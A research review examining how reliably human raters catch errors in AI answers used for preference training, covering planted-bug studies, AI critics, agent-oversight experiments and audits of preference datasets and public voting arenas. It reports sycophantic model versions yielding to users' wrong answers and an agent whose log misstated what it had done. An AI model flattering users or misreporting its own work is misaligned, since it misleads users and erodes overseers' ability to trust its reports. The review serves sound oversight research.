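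Answers that raters perceived as more assertive also received higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although raters may perceive an answer as assertive because it is good. At a given quality score, Llama 2 was more assertive than the other models. Meta had trained it with RLHF, which may explain the difference, but the models' training differed in other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

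Raters may penalize doubt more than they reward confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets of preference comparisons for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I'm certain". Phrases expressing doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters most favored texts that used neither and just stated the answer.

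The differences are small, and raters may be right to reject some hesitant answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the answers expressing doubt were correct, compared with 53% of those expressing certainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates tone from correctness by adding expressions of doubt to fixed answers, but it tests reward models, not people. When the correct answer contained doubt, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

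Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment that suggests why plain statements do so well. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, as often as on openings that expressed certainty, and chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with doubt. People are therefore likely to trust a false answer that is stated plainly, but to check one that admits doubt and so discover the error.

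### Accuracy and manner in a current model

Most of these experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, which made different mistakes from current ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy and independent judgement before agreement, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to a factual question, the version instructed to prioritise accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

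About 400 people then used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the version without instructions. Extra flattery did not significantly raise ratings above those of the version without instructions.

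These raters did not score the factual questions, so they may never have seen the errors that separated the versions in the first test. Their ratings show that a manner that protects accuracy can lower people's approval of a model, but not that the raters noticed false claims and forgave them. Training on such ratings could still discourage a model from correcting its users.

The result is also the closest these experiments come to measuring how much rudeness affects ratings. Naveed and Fain had told the accurate version to remain respectful, but people may have experienced disagreement itself as disrespectful. To isolate the effect of rudeness, researchers would need to show raters polite and rude versions of the same answer.

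## How many planted errors reviewers find

When an error gets a low weight in a rating experiment, raters may have forgiven it or missed it. Experimenters can distinguish the two by planting errors and asking people to look for them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data.

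### Bugs planted in code

The researchers took answers consisting mostly of Python code from OpenAI's RLHF data. They paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into the code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. In the paper's example, the edited function returns several references to a single empty list instead of several separate empty lists. The output looks right when printed, but anything later added to one list appears in all of them.

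Contractors also tried their bugs on an AI critic, a model that writes comments on faults in an answer. The researchers asked for bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the research team and the critics to find.

Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the altered code. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task. The median review took about 50 minutes. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment spent less than a minute and a half on a pair of answers, so that kind of haste cannot explain what these reviewers missed. Contractors then judged whether each review had pointed out the planted bug. They had a description of the bug but did not know whether a person or a model had written the review.

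CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. So did ChatGPT, which had no such training. Contractors preferred the models' critiques of this code to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and gave three reasons for the difference, ranked by their impression of importance rather than by measurement. First, the reviews were short, with fewer comments than reviewers made when they had AI help. Second, reviewers sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, for example of a particular Python library. Third, some of the bugs were hard to spot. Better instructions or pay might lengthen reviews, and developers could match tasks to people who know the library, but neither would do much about bugs that even a diligent expert would miss.

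The experiment counts a bug as caught only if the reviewer wrote it down. Reviews were short, so a reviewer who had already listed two problems may have noticed a third and left it out. The planted bugs were mostly severe, though, so this probably accounts for few of the misses.

The comparison with CriticGPT is somewhat unfair to people, because most of CriticGPT's training data consisted of planted bugs like those in the test. The comparison with ChatGPT does not have that problem. McAleese and colleagues think it "surely possible" to find people who would outperform the models, but these reviewers were representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI used.

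### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planted bugs may be harder or easier to find than those a model makes itself, so McAleese and colleagues also collected bugs that ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had pointed out. Human reviews of this second set were more often comprehensive, meaning they missed no clear and severe problem. These bugs were also less severe on average than the planted ones.

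Neither set is a fair sample of the errors in training data. The planted set has too many difficult bugs because contractors tried to hide them. The natural set contains only bugs that somebody had already found, so it leaves out those that no rater noticed. Both sets consist of faults that a reviewer can point to in one place in a short program, whereas a real bug may be spread over many lines or files. A detection rate from such a test is therefore not a good estimate of how often raters catch errors in ordinary work.

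Planted errors are not always harder to find than natural ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected long answers in which experts had marked the errors, some natural and some planted, and measured how well people could tell sound material from flawed.

| Material and reviewer | Source of the errors | Flawed items rejected | Sound items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions, one clinician | GPT-4's own mistakes | 44% | 92% |
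| Solutions to programming problems, programmers | Bugs GPT-4 inserted on request | 98% | 99% |
| Sentences in legal arguments, one lawyer | GPT models arguing for a set answer | 82% | 96% |
| Sentences in surgical arguments, majority of three clinicians | GPT models arguing for a set answer | 90% | 92% |

Clinicians accepted more than half of the flawed medical answers, although no one had tried to hide the flaws. The questions were difficult. GPT-4 had answered four out of five incorrectly, and the first page of Google results did not contain the answers. The clinicians who helped to build the set could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, yet their answers matched the official key only a little more than half the time. Someone who doesn't know the right answer is unlikely to notice that a fluent argument supports a wrong one. Some of the disagreement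 with the key may reflect differences between British and American practice, so Recchia and colleagues left out the 97 of 319 questions on which neither clinician had agreed with it.

The programmers' task was much easier to check, because each program either solved a precisely stated problem or did not. The people who vetted the collection had to support a verdict of "wrong" with an input that made the program fail, and a verdict of "right" with four test cases it passed. OpenAI's reviewers could also run code, but they had to decide what to look for and when to stop. Having to produce a failing case may explain much of the difference, although the bugs and the programs differed too.

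The high rates for legal and surgical sentences should be corrected downward, because Recchia and colleagues tested people only on sentences that the experts who built the set agreed on. In the surgical arguments, both experts flagged 598 sentences, and only one expert flagged another 479. If every flag was correct and the experts' misses were unrelated, each expert found about 71% of the flawed sentences. Some of the 479 flags were probably mistaken, which would make the true figure higher. But flaws that are hard for everyone would make it lower, because both experts would tend to miss them.

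Rejecting an answer is also easier than finding what is wrong with it. For 125 flawed medical answers, a clinician's description of the error matched the recorded error only 34% of the time, as judged by an AI model. A clinician who rejected an answer for the wrong reason would still give the correct preference label.

These rates can be turned into the choices that RLHF uses. Suppose a rater judges two answers separately, prefers the one that seems right, and tosses a coin if both verdicts are the same. Let h be the share of flawed answers the rater rejects and f the share of sound answers the rater wrongly rejects. The sound answer then wins with probability

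$$\frac{1 + h - f}{2}$$

This is the earlier formula for uneven detection with d replaced by h − f, so false alarms cancel detections one for one. With the figures in the table, the sound medical answer would win 68% of comparisons and the sound program 98%. Raters may do better in real comparisons, because a second answer that contradicts the first can alert them to a problem.

People do not seem to overlook errors merely because a machine made them. Contractors at OpenAI missed many bugs that other people had inserted into code written by a model. In *FindTheFlaws*, programmers found almost every bug that a model had inserted into programs written by people. Neither experiment compared the same error in human-written and AI-written work, so they cannot rule out an effect of the surrounding text, such as an AI's uniformly confident prose.

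### AI critics and invented bugs

Developers can show people a model's comments to help them find errors they would otherwise miss. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes models trained to criticise summaries. According to Recchia and colleagues, people who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

CriticGPT applied the idea to code by quoting passages from an answer and commenting on each. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT identified this security hole, but in the same review it overstated the seriousness of other issues in the code.

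McAleese and colleagues measured how often AI critiques contained nitpicks, which are small and unhelpful complaints, and invented bugs. Models produced both much more often than human reviewers did. CriticGPT produced them less often than ChatGPT, but the researchers still considered its rate quite high.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug but also more likely to include a false claim, so it is hard to get one without the other. The researchers built a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one by its predicted quality plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it comments on. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers do not know which bonus size would produce the best training data.

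If a critic raises the share of flawed answers that raters reject by ten percentage points, but also raises the share of sound answers they reject by ten points, the resulting preferences are no better than before, according to the formula for comparisons. Raters do not believe every false alarm, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that they sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

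In OpenAI's experiment, contractors received a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people working without help. On naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred the joint reviews to the unaided ones about 60% of the time.

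Contractors often left CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT overlooked was likely to stay in the code. These omissions were probably not random, because CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This suggests that when a critic is trained on one collection of errors, the ratings can miss types of error that are rare in that collection.

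Critics also failed to help in the experiment closest to an ordinary preference comparison. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems became harder, and a critic's comments made no significant difference. The researchers had to ask ChatGPT many times to get any correct solutions, while the critic had only one attempt at each review. They suspect this imbalance explains why the critic didn't help. The critic was also an early version, used without the search procedure.

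OpenAI later described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment. A more recent code reviewer, based on GPT-5.1-Codex, can access the whole code repository. It finds more real bugs and raises fewer false alarms than its GPT-5 counterpart, but its developers still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to find more bugs.

### Answers already rated flawless

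McAleese and colleagues also used a critic to search for errors that raters had missed. They ran it on a large subset of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

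The 24% and the 6% have different bases, so they don't show that critics quadruple the number of errors people find. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, with no critic to pick out the suspicious ones. If the critic reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, exactly what the second raters found without help. If it reported problems in half of them, the share would be 12%. Part of the difference therefore comes from selecting answers, and part may come from seeing the critique.

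The 6% could understate how many "flawless" answers were faulty, because a second rater without help may overlook the same errors as the first. The 24% could be too high, since a confident critique may lead a reviewer to rate an answer lower than it deserves.

When reviewers were shown a problem, they marked many of these answers down substantially, so the first raters had probably overlooked those faults rather than dismissed them as unimportant. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the reviewer either rejected the criticism or did not think it serious enough to change the rating much, and the published figure doesn't separate the two.

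### Easy and difficult questions

Ordinary users seldom have an hour to review an answer, and they may not know the subject. If models failed only on questions that look difficult, users would still know when to be careful. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 to see whether their failures followed this pattern.

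The researchers used five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of information, such as sorting a patient's prescriptions into a list. A typical geography question asks for the largest city within 98 km of Altea in Spain. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it, based on a survey of what people find hard. In a second survey, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure.

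The researchers looked for a level of difficulty at which people rarely mistook a wrong answer for a correct one, and found it only for easy additions and a fairly wide range of anagrams. Even when an anagram is hard to solve, anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters. But someone who doesn't know the area around Altea can't tell by looking at a city's name whether it is the right answer. Supervision therefore depends more on how hard an answer is to verify than on how hard the question is to answer.

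Participants also did not reject answers more often as questions got harder, even though the models made more mistakes. They could recognise that a question was hard and still accept a wrong answer to it. Most participants were not experts, so the finding applies more to the general public than to specialist raters. The measure counts the wrong answers people accepted, not just the share of wrong answers they missed, so it also depends on how often the models erred.

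The study also found that models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often than the raw predictors, but when they were not correct, they were much more likely to give a plausible wrong answer than to avoid the question. This makes people's failure to catch wrong answers more serious, because they often accept a wrong answer but would notice at once if the model had not answered.

Something other than human preferences could also be the cause. The study compared raw and adapted versions of the same models in two families. Meta adapted its LLaMA 2 chat models with RLHF, but the adapted BLOOM models were trained on collections of example tasks, without preference comparisons. The study also left out models that reason at length or use tools, as most current systems do.

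### Checking an agent's work

More recent experiments examine agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. A person checking an agent has to judge a long series of actions as well as an answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, made the errors itself while operating a web browser, so none were planted. The researchers established the correct results themselves.

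In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. For a preference comparison, noticing an error might be enough even if the person can't fix it.

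Another participant asked for a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log showed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. This is a small, real instance of the problem Lang and colleagues analysed, in which a person judges a record of events rather than the events themselves. Unlike the person in their example, this participant could have checked the cart, because the browser was on the screen.

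Other participants noticed a problem but gave it little weight. One saw that the agent had returned five of six recipes and thought this was "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer missed an error or gave it little weight, since five of six recipes may have been enough for that person's purpose.

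The second study asked people to judge finished tasks with one of three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed the steps, a short text cited evidence for the result, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Based on the paper's percentages, people judged wrong results correctly 9 times out of 23 with the flowchart, 12 out of 23 with the text and 15 out of 23 with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. But participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of sensible steps strengthens that impression while leaving out the detail in which a step went wrong.

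In the third study, the researchers built the specification into a new display with links to the evidence and compared it with the agent's usual log. Participants judged eight results, half of them wrong, from an agent running on GPT-5. They saw four with each display. They could use the web freely, with a soft limit of five minutes per task, and took just under four minutes on average.

| | Usual log | New display |
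|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all tasks | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The counts in the second row follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct results, not from finding more errors. Participants rejected two correct results with the usual log and none with the new display. With the new display, they rejected wrong results faster but still accepted 11 of 24, and with more confidence than before. The researchers suspect that the display's green check marks contributed. A check mark appeared whenever the agent's own log recorded a requirement as met, even if the log was mistaken.

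Twelve participants are too few to give a precise detection rate. The conditions also favoured detection in one way, because participants knew their job was to decide whether each result was correct. Several doubted that they would check as carefully in everyday use.

### What prompts people to check

In normal use, people have to decide whether to check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about their own checking habits, 75% said they checked its output at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never did. A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as websites found through a search engine.

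These are self-reports, and "at least sometimes" includes someone who checks one answer in fifty. The respondents' reasons are more informative. Eleven per cent check when a result looks suspicious, sounds absurd or contradicts what they already know. That habit works well for conspicuous errors but badly for subtle ones, which give the reader no reason to start checking. Kelley and colleagues make the same point, and add that people may become less inclined to check as mistakes become rarer or subtler. Some respondents had already stopped because earlier answers had turned out well, and others said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time.

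A user who suspects that an AI's answer is wrong may not check it, and one who checks may not find the error or act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as shopping and medical decisions, and found that researchers had seldom measured these steps separately. Nearly all the studies recorded whether people relied on the AI's answer, but few recorded whether they had doubted it. A study that records only reliance can't show whether someone who relied on a wrong answer never doubted it, or doubted it and failed at a later step.

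In the review, general warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. In one experiment, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw source citations or inconsistencies, but explanations alone could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. In an experiment covering three kinds of task, people caught more of an AI's errors when they had a description of where it tended to fail.

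## Audits of preference data and public votes

Stored preferences show what raters chose in ordinary work, when nobody had planted errors or asked them to look for any. Researchers can re-examine these choices with more time and better tools than the raters had. But they usually can't ask the raters for their reasons, so an auditor who disagrees with a choice has to work out whether the rater missed an error or judged the answer by different criteria.

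### Wrong answers that raters chose

HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, contains about 169,000 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to pick out the dataset's mathematical questions, drew 50 at random and had three annotators mark whether the chosen answer was accurate. More than 40% of these chosen answers were wrong.

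Some of these choices were plainly bad. One user asked for the square root of 9, and the rater preferred "Is that 3.16" to "3". In another pair, both answers were wrong. The user wanted to solve 23z + 3 = 10, where z is about 0.30, and the rater chose the closer answer, 0.7, over 2.6.

The 40% figure alone doesn't show how often raters chose badly, because Góral and colleagues graded only the chosen answers. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and raters pick between them by coin flip, 40% of the chosen answers will be wrong. The share is also 40% if the model gets only 37% right but raters always pick a correct answer when there is one. In that case the chosen answer is wrong only when both are, which happens in 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%, of pairs if the two answers succeed or fail independently. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to find the pairs with exactly one correct answer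 and count how often raters chose the wrong one. A sample of 50 also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Góral and colleagues suspect that people tend to pick from the options they are given even when none is right. They gave 50 volunteers a quiz of 30 sums, each with two answer options, and in three of the sums both options were wrong. The volunteers could type any response, but 14 of them didn't object to any of the three. This habit may explain why raters seldom complain when both answers are wrong, but it can't explain the square root of 9 example, where the correct answer was available.

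When both answers are wrong, raters can choose between them only on their other differences, such as the friendly "I hope this helps!" at the end of the solution that gave 0.7. For Llama 3.1, Meta avoided this problem by letting raters write their own answer when neither was satisfactory.

### Labels that contradict similar labels

A much larger audit of HH-RLHF, from July 2026, searched for labels that clash with the labels on similar requests. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, wanted to check all 160,800 training comparisons without paying for a powerful AI model to judge each one. For every comparison they retrieved the 15 others with the most similar requests. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then read the conversation and both replies, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. They repeated this 15 times,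 each time first showing the model one of the similar comparisons with its label. The score is the average change in log-probability:

$$e_i = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\Big[\log P(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{example}_j) - \log P(\text{choice}_i)\Big]$$

The researchers standardised each score against the scores of the similar comparisons. A strongly negative result means the model gave the choice a much lower probability after being shown how raters judged similar requests. A strongly positive result usually means the model gave the choice a very low probability at first and the examples raised it somewhat. Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 comparisons with the most extreme results in either direction, about 5% of the total.

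Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed each flagged comparison alongside the similar one that had lowered its probability most, and judged whether either label was objectively wrong. The instructions excluded toss-ups and matters of taste. Gemini judged the flagged label wrong in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 comparisons drawn at random.

The 32.4% applies to labels selected because they looked suspicious, so it mainly shows that the flagging works. The random sample better represents the whole dataset, and it suggests that Gemini would judge about one label in seven wrong. Other random samples in the same audit gave rates between 16% and 20%.

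Another arbitrator might have given quite different rates. Song and colleagues also ran Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 on 450 flagged comparisons from the dataset's test portion. The contradiction rate was 38% with Gemini, 35% with Llama and 25% with Claude. All three models gave the same verdict on 48% of the pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance if their verdicts were independent. Only 38 of the 191 labels that Gemini marked wrong in this set were also marked wrong by both other models.

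Those 38 are probably real mistakes. When Song and colleagues had three more models judge which reply was better, the models went against the human label on 87–95% of them, compared with about 37% of the full test set. But AI models may share preferences that people don't, and Song and colleagues collected no new human judgements. They also told the arbitrator to put harmlessness before helpfulness, a priority the original raters may not have applied.

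Song and colleagues found that raters had preferred some replies with subtle errors that take some checking, including invented history, incorrect scientific definitions and fake web addresses. Raters had also preferred replies with conspicuous faults, including some that stopped in mid-sentence, repeated themselves in a loop or lectured the user. In one comparison, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home, and the chosen reply suggests trying to drive first as a test. The audit shows that raters sometimes let conspicuous errors through, but it gives only examples of each type and no counts, so it can't show whether subtle errors get through more often.

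The audit is also poorly suited to finding errors that raters generally miss, because labels that share a mistake don't contradict one another. It could still flag such a label if the small language model had learned the relevant fact and rated the choice implausible, but the comparison with other raters would not have helped.

The method can work well when one rater catches an error that another misses. Song and colleagues also audited HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which raters score individual answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. In one example, a student asked for studies of road reporting systems, and the model listed several reports attributed to bodies such as the engineering association IEEE. The rater gave the answer a 4, but the researchers could not verify the sources. When an answer to a similar request cited equally unverifiable statistics, a different rater gave it a 1. Another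 answer with a top score listed the dates of Thursdays in 2024 and got them all wrong.

Such cases were rare. Among 8,433 answers with the top score, the method flagged 70 suspicious pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of them, compared with 4 of 70 pairs that the method had not flagged. Song and colleagues suggest that fluent, well-formatted falsehoods persuade raters, but they didn't test this explanation. The low-scoring rater may also have disliked something other than the invented statistics.

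Correcting HH-RLHF made little difference to a model trained on it. Song and colleagues reversed 2,890 labels and removed 974 comparisons in which both labels seemed wrong. Training on the corrected data raised the model's accuracy at predicting the original test labels from 68.5% to 69.0%.

### Citations that only look like support

Readers can see at a glance that an answer has citations, but they have to know or open the source to tell whether it supports the claim. Citations are therefore a good way to test whether people prefer answers that merely cite sources or answers whose sources support their claims.

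Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from a public website. Users put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers extended the Bradley-Terry formula to include features of the answers:

$$\text{log-odds that A wins} = (\text{strength}_A - \text{strength}_B) + \gamma\,(\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B)$$

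The feature could be length or the number of citations, and γ measures how strongly it is associated with winning. If γ is 0.29, an answer one unit ahead on that feature but otherwise equal would win 57% of the time.

For about 800 conversations, an AI system split each answer into claims, read the cited web pages and judged whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Voters rewarded supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) almost equally, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant pages covered a related subject or supported a slightly different claim, so a voter would have had to read closely to notice the problem.

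These are correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may also cover more ground, which a voter could reasonably like. Still, if most voters had checked the sources and cared about what they found, the two coefficients should have been further apart.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from a similar website for questions about scientific literature. The site's initial votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim had one of −0.154. Length also mattered less, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena.

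*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,249 of the SciArena votes and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset in which annotators with PhD-level training judged answers to scientific questions. In ResearchQA, an increase of one standard deviation in mismatched citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. A citation is mismatched if a number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or an entry has no number in the text. A careful reader can find this fault without opening a source, so the result doesn't show that the annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims.

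To make the results easier to compare, the table converts the coefficients from the two arenas into percentage-point changes from an even chance. The studies scaled their features differently, so only the signs and rough sizes are comparable.

| Change in the answer | Search Arena, public voters | SciArena, researchers | Same SciArena votes, Hou and colleagues | ResearchQA, PhD-level annotators |
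|---|---|---|---|---|
| More citations | +5 | +1 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More supporting citations | +7 | +4 | not tested | not tested |
| More irrelevant citations | +7 | −4 (includes contradicting ones) | not tested | not tested |
| More mismatched citations | not tested | not tested | not tested | −10 |
| Longer answer | +8 | +3.5 | no significant effect | +21 |

Differences in method explain part of the variation. Two analyses of largely the same SciArena votes gave opposite signs for the number of citations. Hou and colleagues controlled for the variety of cited sources, so a higher count in their analysis mostly means citing the same sources again. Their negative figure suggests that researchers dislike repeated references rather than well-supported answers. Zhao and colleagues also combined irrelevant and contradicting citations, which Miroyan and colleagues kept separate. The contradicting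 citations alone might account for some of the negative coefficient.

The weaker preference for length in SciArena may come from the task. When Search Arena users asked simple factual questions, the coefficient for length fell to 0.156, close to the 0.141 for the researchers in SciArena. SciArena also removed headings, bold type and lists, and gave both models the same 30 passages from the literature, so the answers had fewer superficial differences. The expert annotators in ResearchQA favoured longer answers more strongly than the public did, so expertise doesn't reliably reduce the preference for length.

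Expertise probably matters for judging whether a citation supports a claim. Researchers who know a field can often recognise an irrelevant paper from its authors and year. The researchers also had a stronger reason to care about citations, since someone who asks about the literature wants sources to use. The effects of expertise and motivation are hard to separate because the researchers judged answers to literature questions, while the public judged answers about everything from sports news to shopping advice. Both groups would have to judge the same answers to separate the two effects.

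AI judges may apply less of this scrutiny than the human annotators did. Hou and colleagues had four open AI models judge the same ResearchQA pairs without access to the sources, and did not find the strong penalty for mismatched citations that people had applied.

### A disputed re-check of public votes

Search Arena is part of Arena, the public voting website formerly called LMArena. Surge AI argues in an undated post on its website that Arena's votes reward style over accuracy. The company re-examined 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

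In one example, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In another, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a baker who swapped one for the other would have far too much batter or far too little.

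Surge AI sells ratings by paid workers to AI developers, and free public votes compete with that service. The company's post does not mention this commercial interest. It also does not explain how the company picked the 500 votes and treated ties, who reviewed the votes, or whether the reviewers knew the original results. It gives no timing data for its claim that voters spend two seconds on a decision.

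Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate is hard to take at face value. A reviewer who flipped a coin between the two answers would disagree with half the votes, so the figure would mean that the votes contain no information about what the reviewers value. Other re-checks found much more agreement. In a study by Miroyan and colleagues, three experts re-judged 100 votes and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 133 public votes on SciArena and called 9% wrong and another 17% debatable. SciArena is their own website, so they had an interest in a good result, and its voters were probably better informed than those Surge AI checked. Surge AI may also have selected doubtful votes or counted ties as disagreements. Its examples show that voters sometimes choose a false answer over a true one, but its percentage can't show how often.

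Arena's developers partly correct for the effect of style on votes. They use the same extended formula as the citation studies, with features such as length and formatting. The formula estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, and the models are then ranked as if their answers had been alike in those features. In the general arena, the coefficient for length was 0.25, which means that an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of votes. The correction removes that advantage from the model's rating.

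Correcting for length and format helps with one complaint but doesn't make voters notice errors. If two answers have the same length and format, the correction makes no difference, and a false statement that nobody noticed still doesn't lower its model's rating. The correction can also take away deserved credit when an answer is longer because it contains more useful information. Because it changes the models' ratings and not the votes, a reward model trained on the raw votes still learns from the vote about the cake pan, along with any general preference for length.

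The *Search Arena* paper, whose authors include founders of the company behind Arena, also disputes what the votes are supposed to measure. It treats the winning answer as the one that suited the user better and does not claim that it is correct. It argues that only the person who wrote the request knows what they wanted from it. This argument is reasonable for a poem or a travel plan but much weaker for the cake pan question, because a baker presumably wanted to know whether the batter would fit. The paper also warns that users may be mistaking heavily cited answers for trustworthy ones.

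According to Surge AI, Arena's leaders publicly acknowledge that voters favour emojis and longer responses, and point to the steps they have taken to correct for this. Both sides therefore agree that style affects votes, but they disagree about whether a statistical correction can make up for careless reading. Nobody has yet measured how large a problem careless reading is.

### When raters disagree without anyone being wrong

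Auditors need to know roughly how often careful people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. They set aside pairs on which raters had only slight preferences. Raters still disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

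The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the apparent causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors, including false facts and garbled text | 14% | 24% |

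One person who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift may want a 50-word answer, while another may want 350 words, and neither is mistaken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such differences in taste influence more than three-quarters of disagreements, and that developers are wrong to treat dissent as noise.

Errors contributed to fewer disagreements. Multiplying the shares suggests that in roughly 5–6% of all pairs in each dataset, raters disagreed partly because of an error. The researchers' error category doesn't separate conspicuous errors from subtle ones, or raters who missed an error from raters who saw it and thought it unimportant.

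This estimate leaves out every error that all the raters missed, because those errors cause no disagreement. If each of four raters independently has a 10% chance of noticing a false date, all four will miss it 66% of the time. They will miss it more often if they share a blind spot. Studying disagreements is therefore best for finding moderately difficult errors, which some raters catch and others miss.

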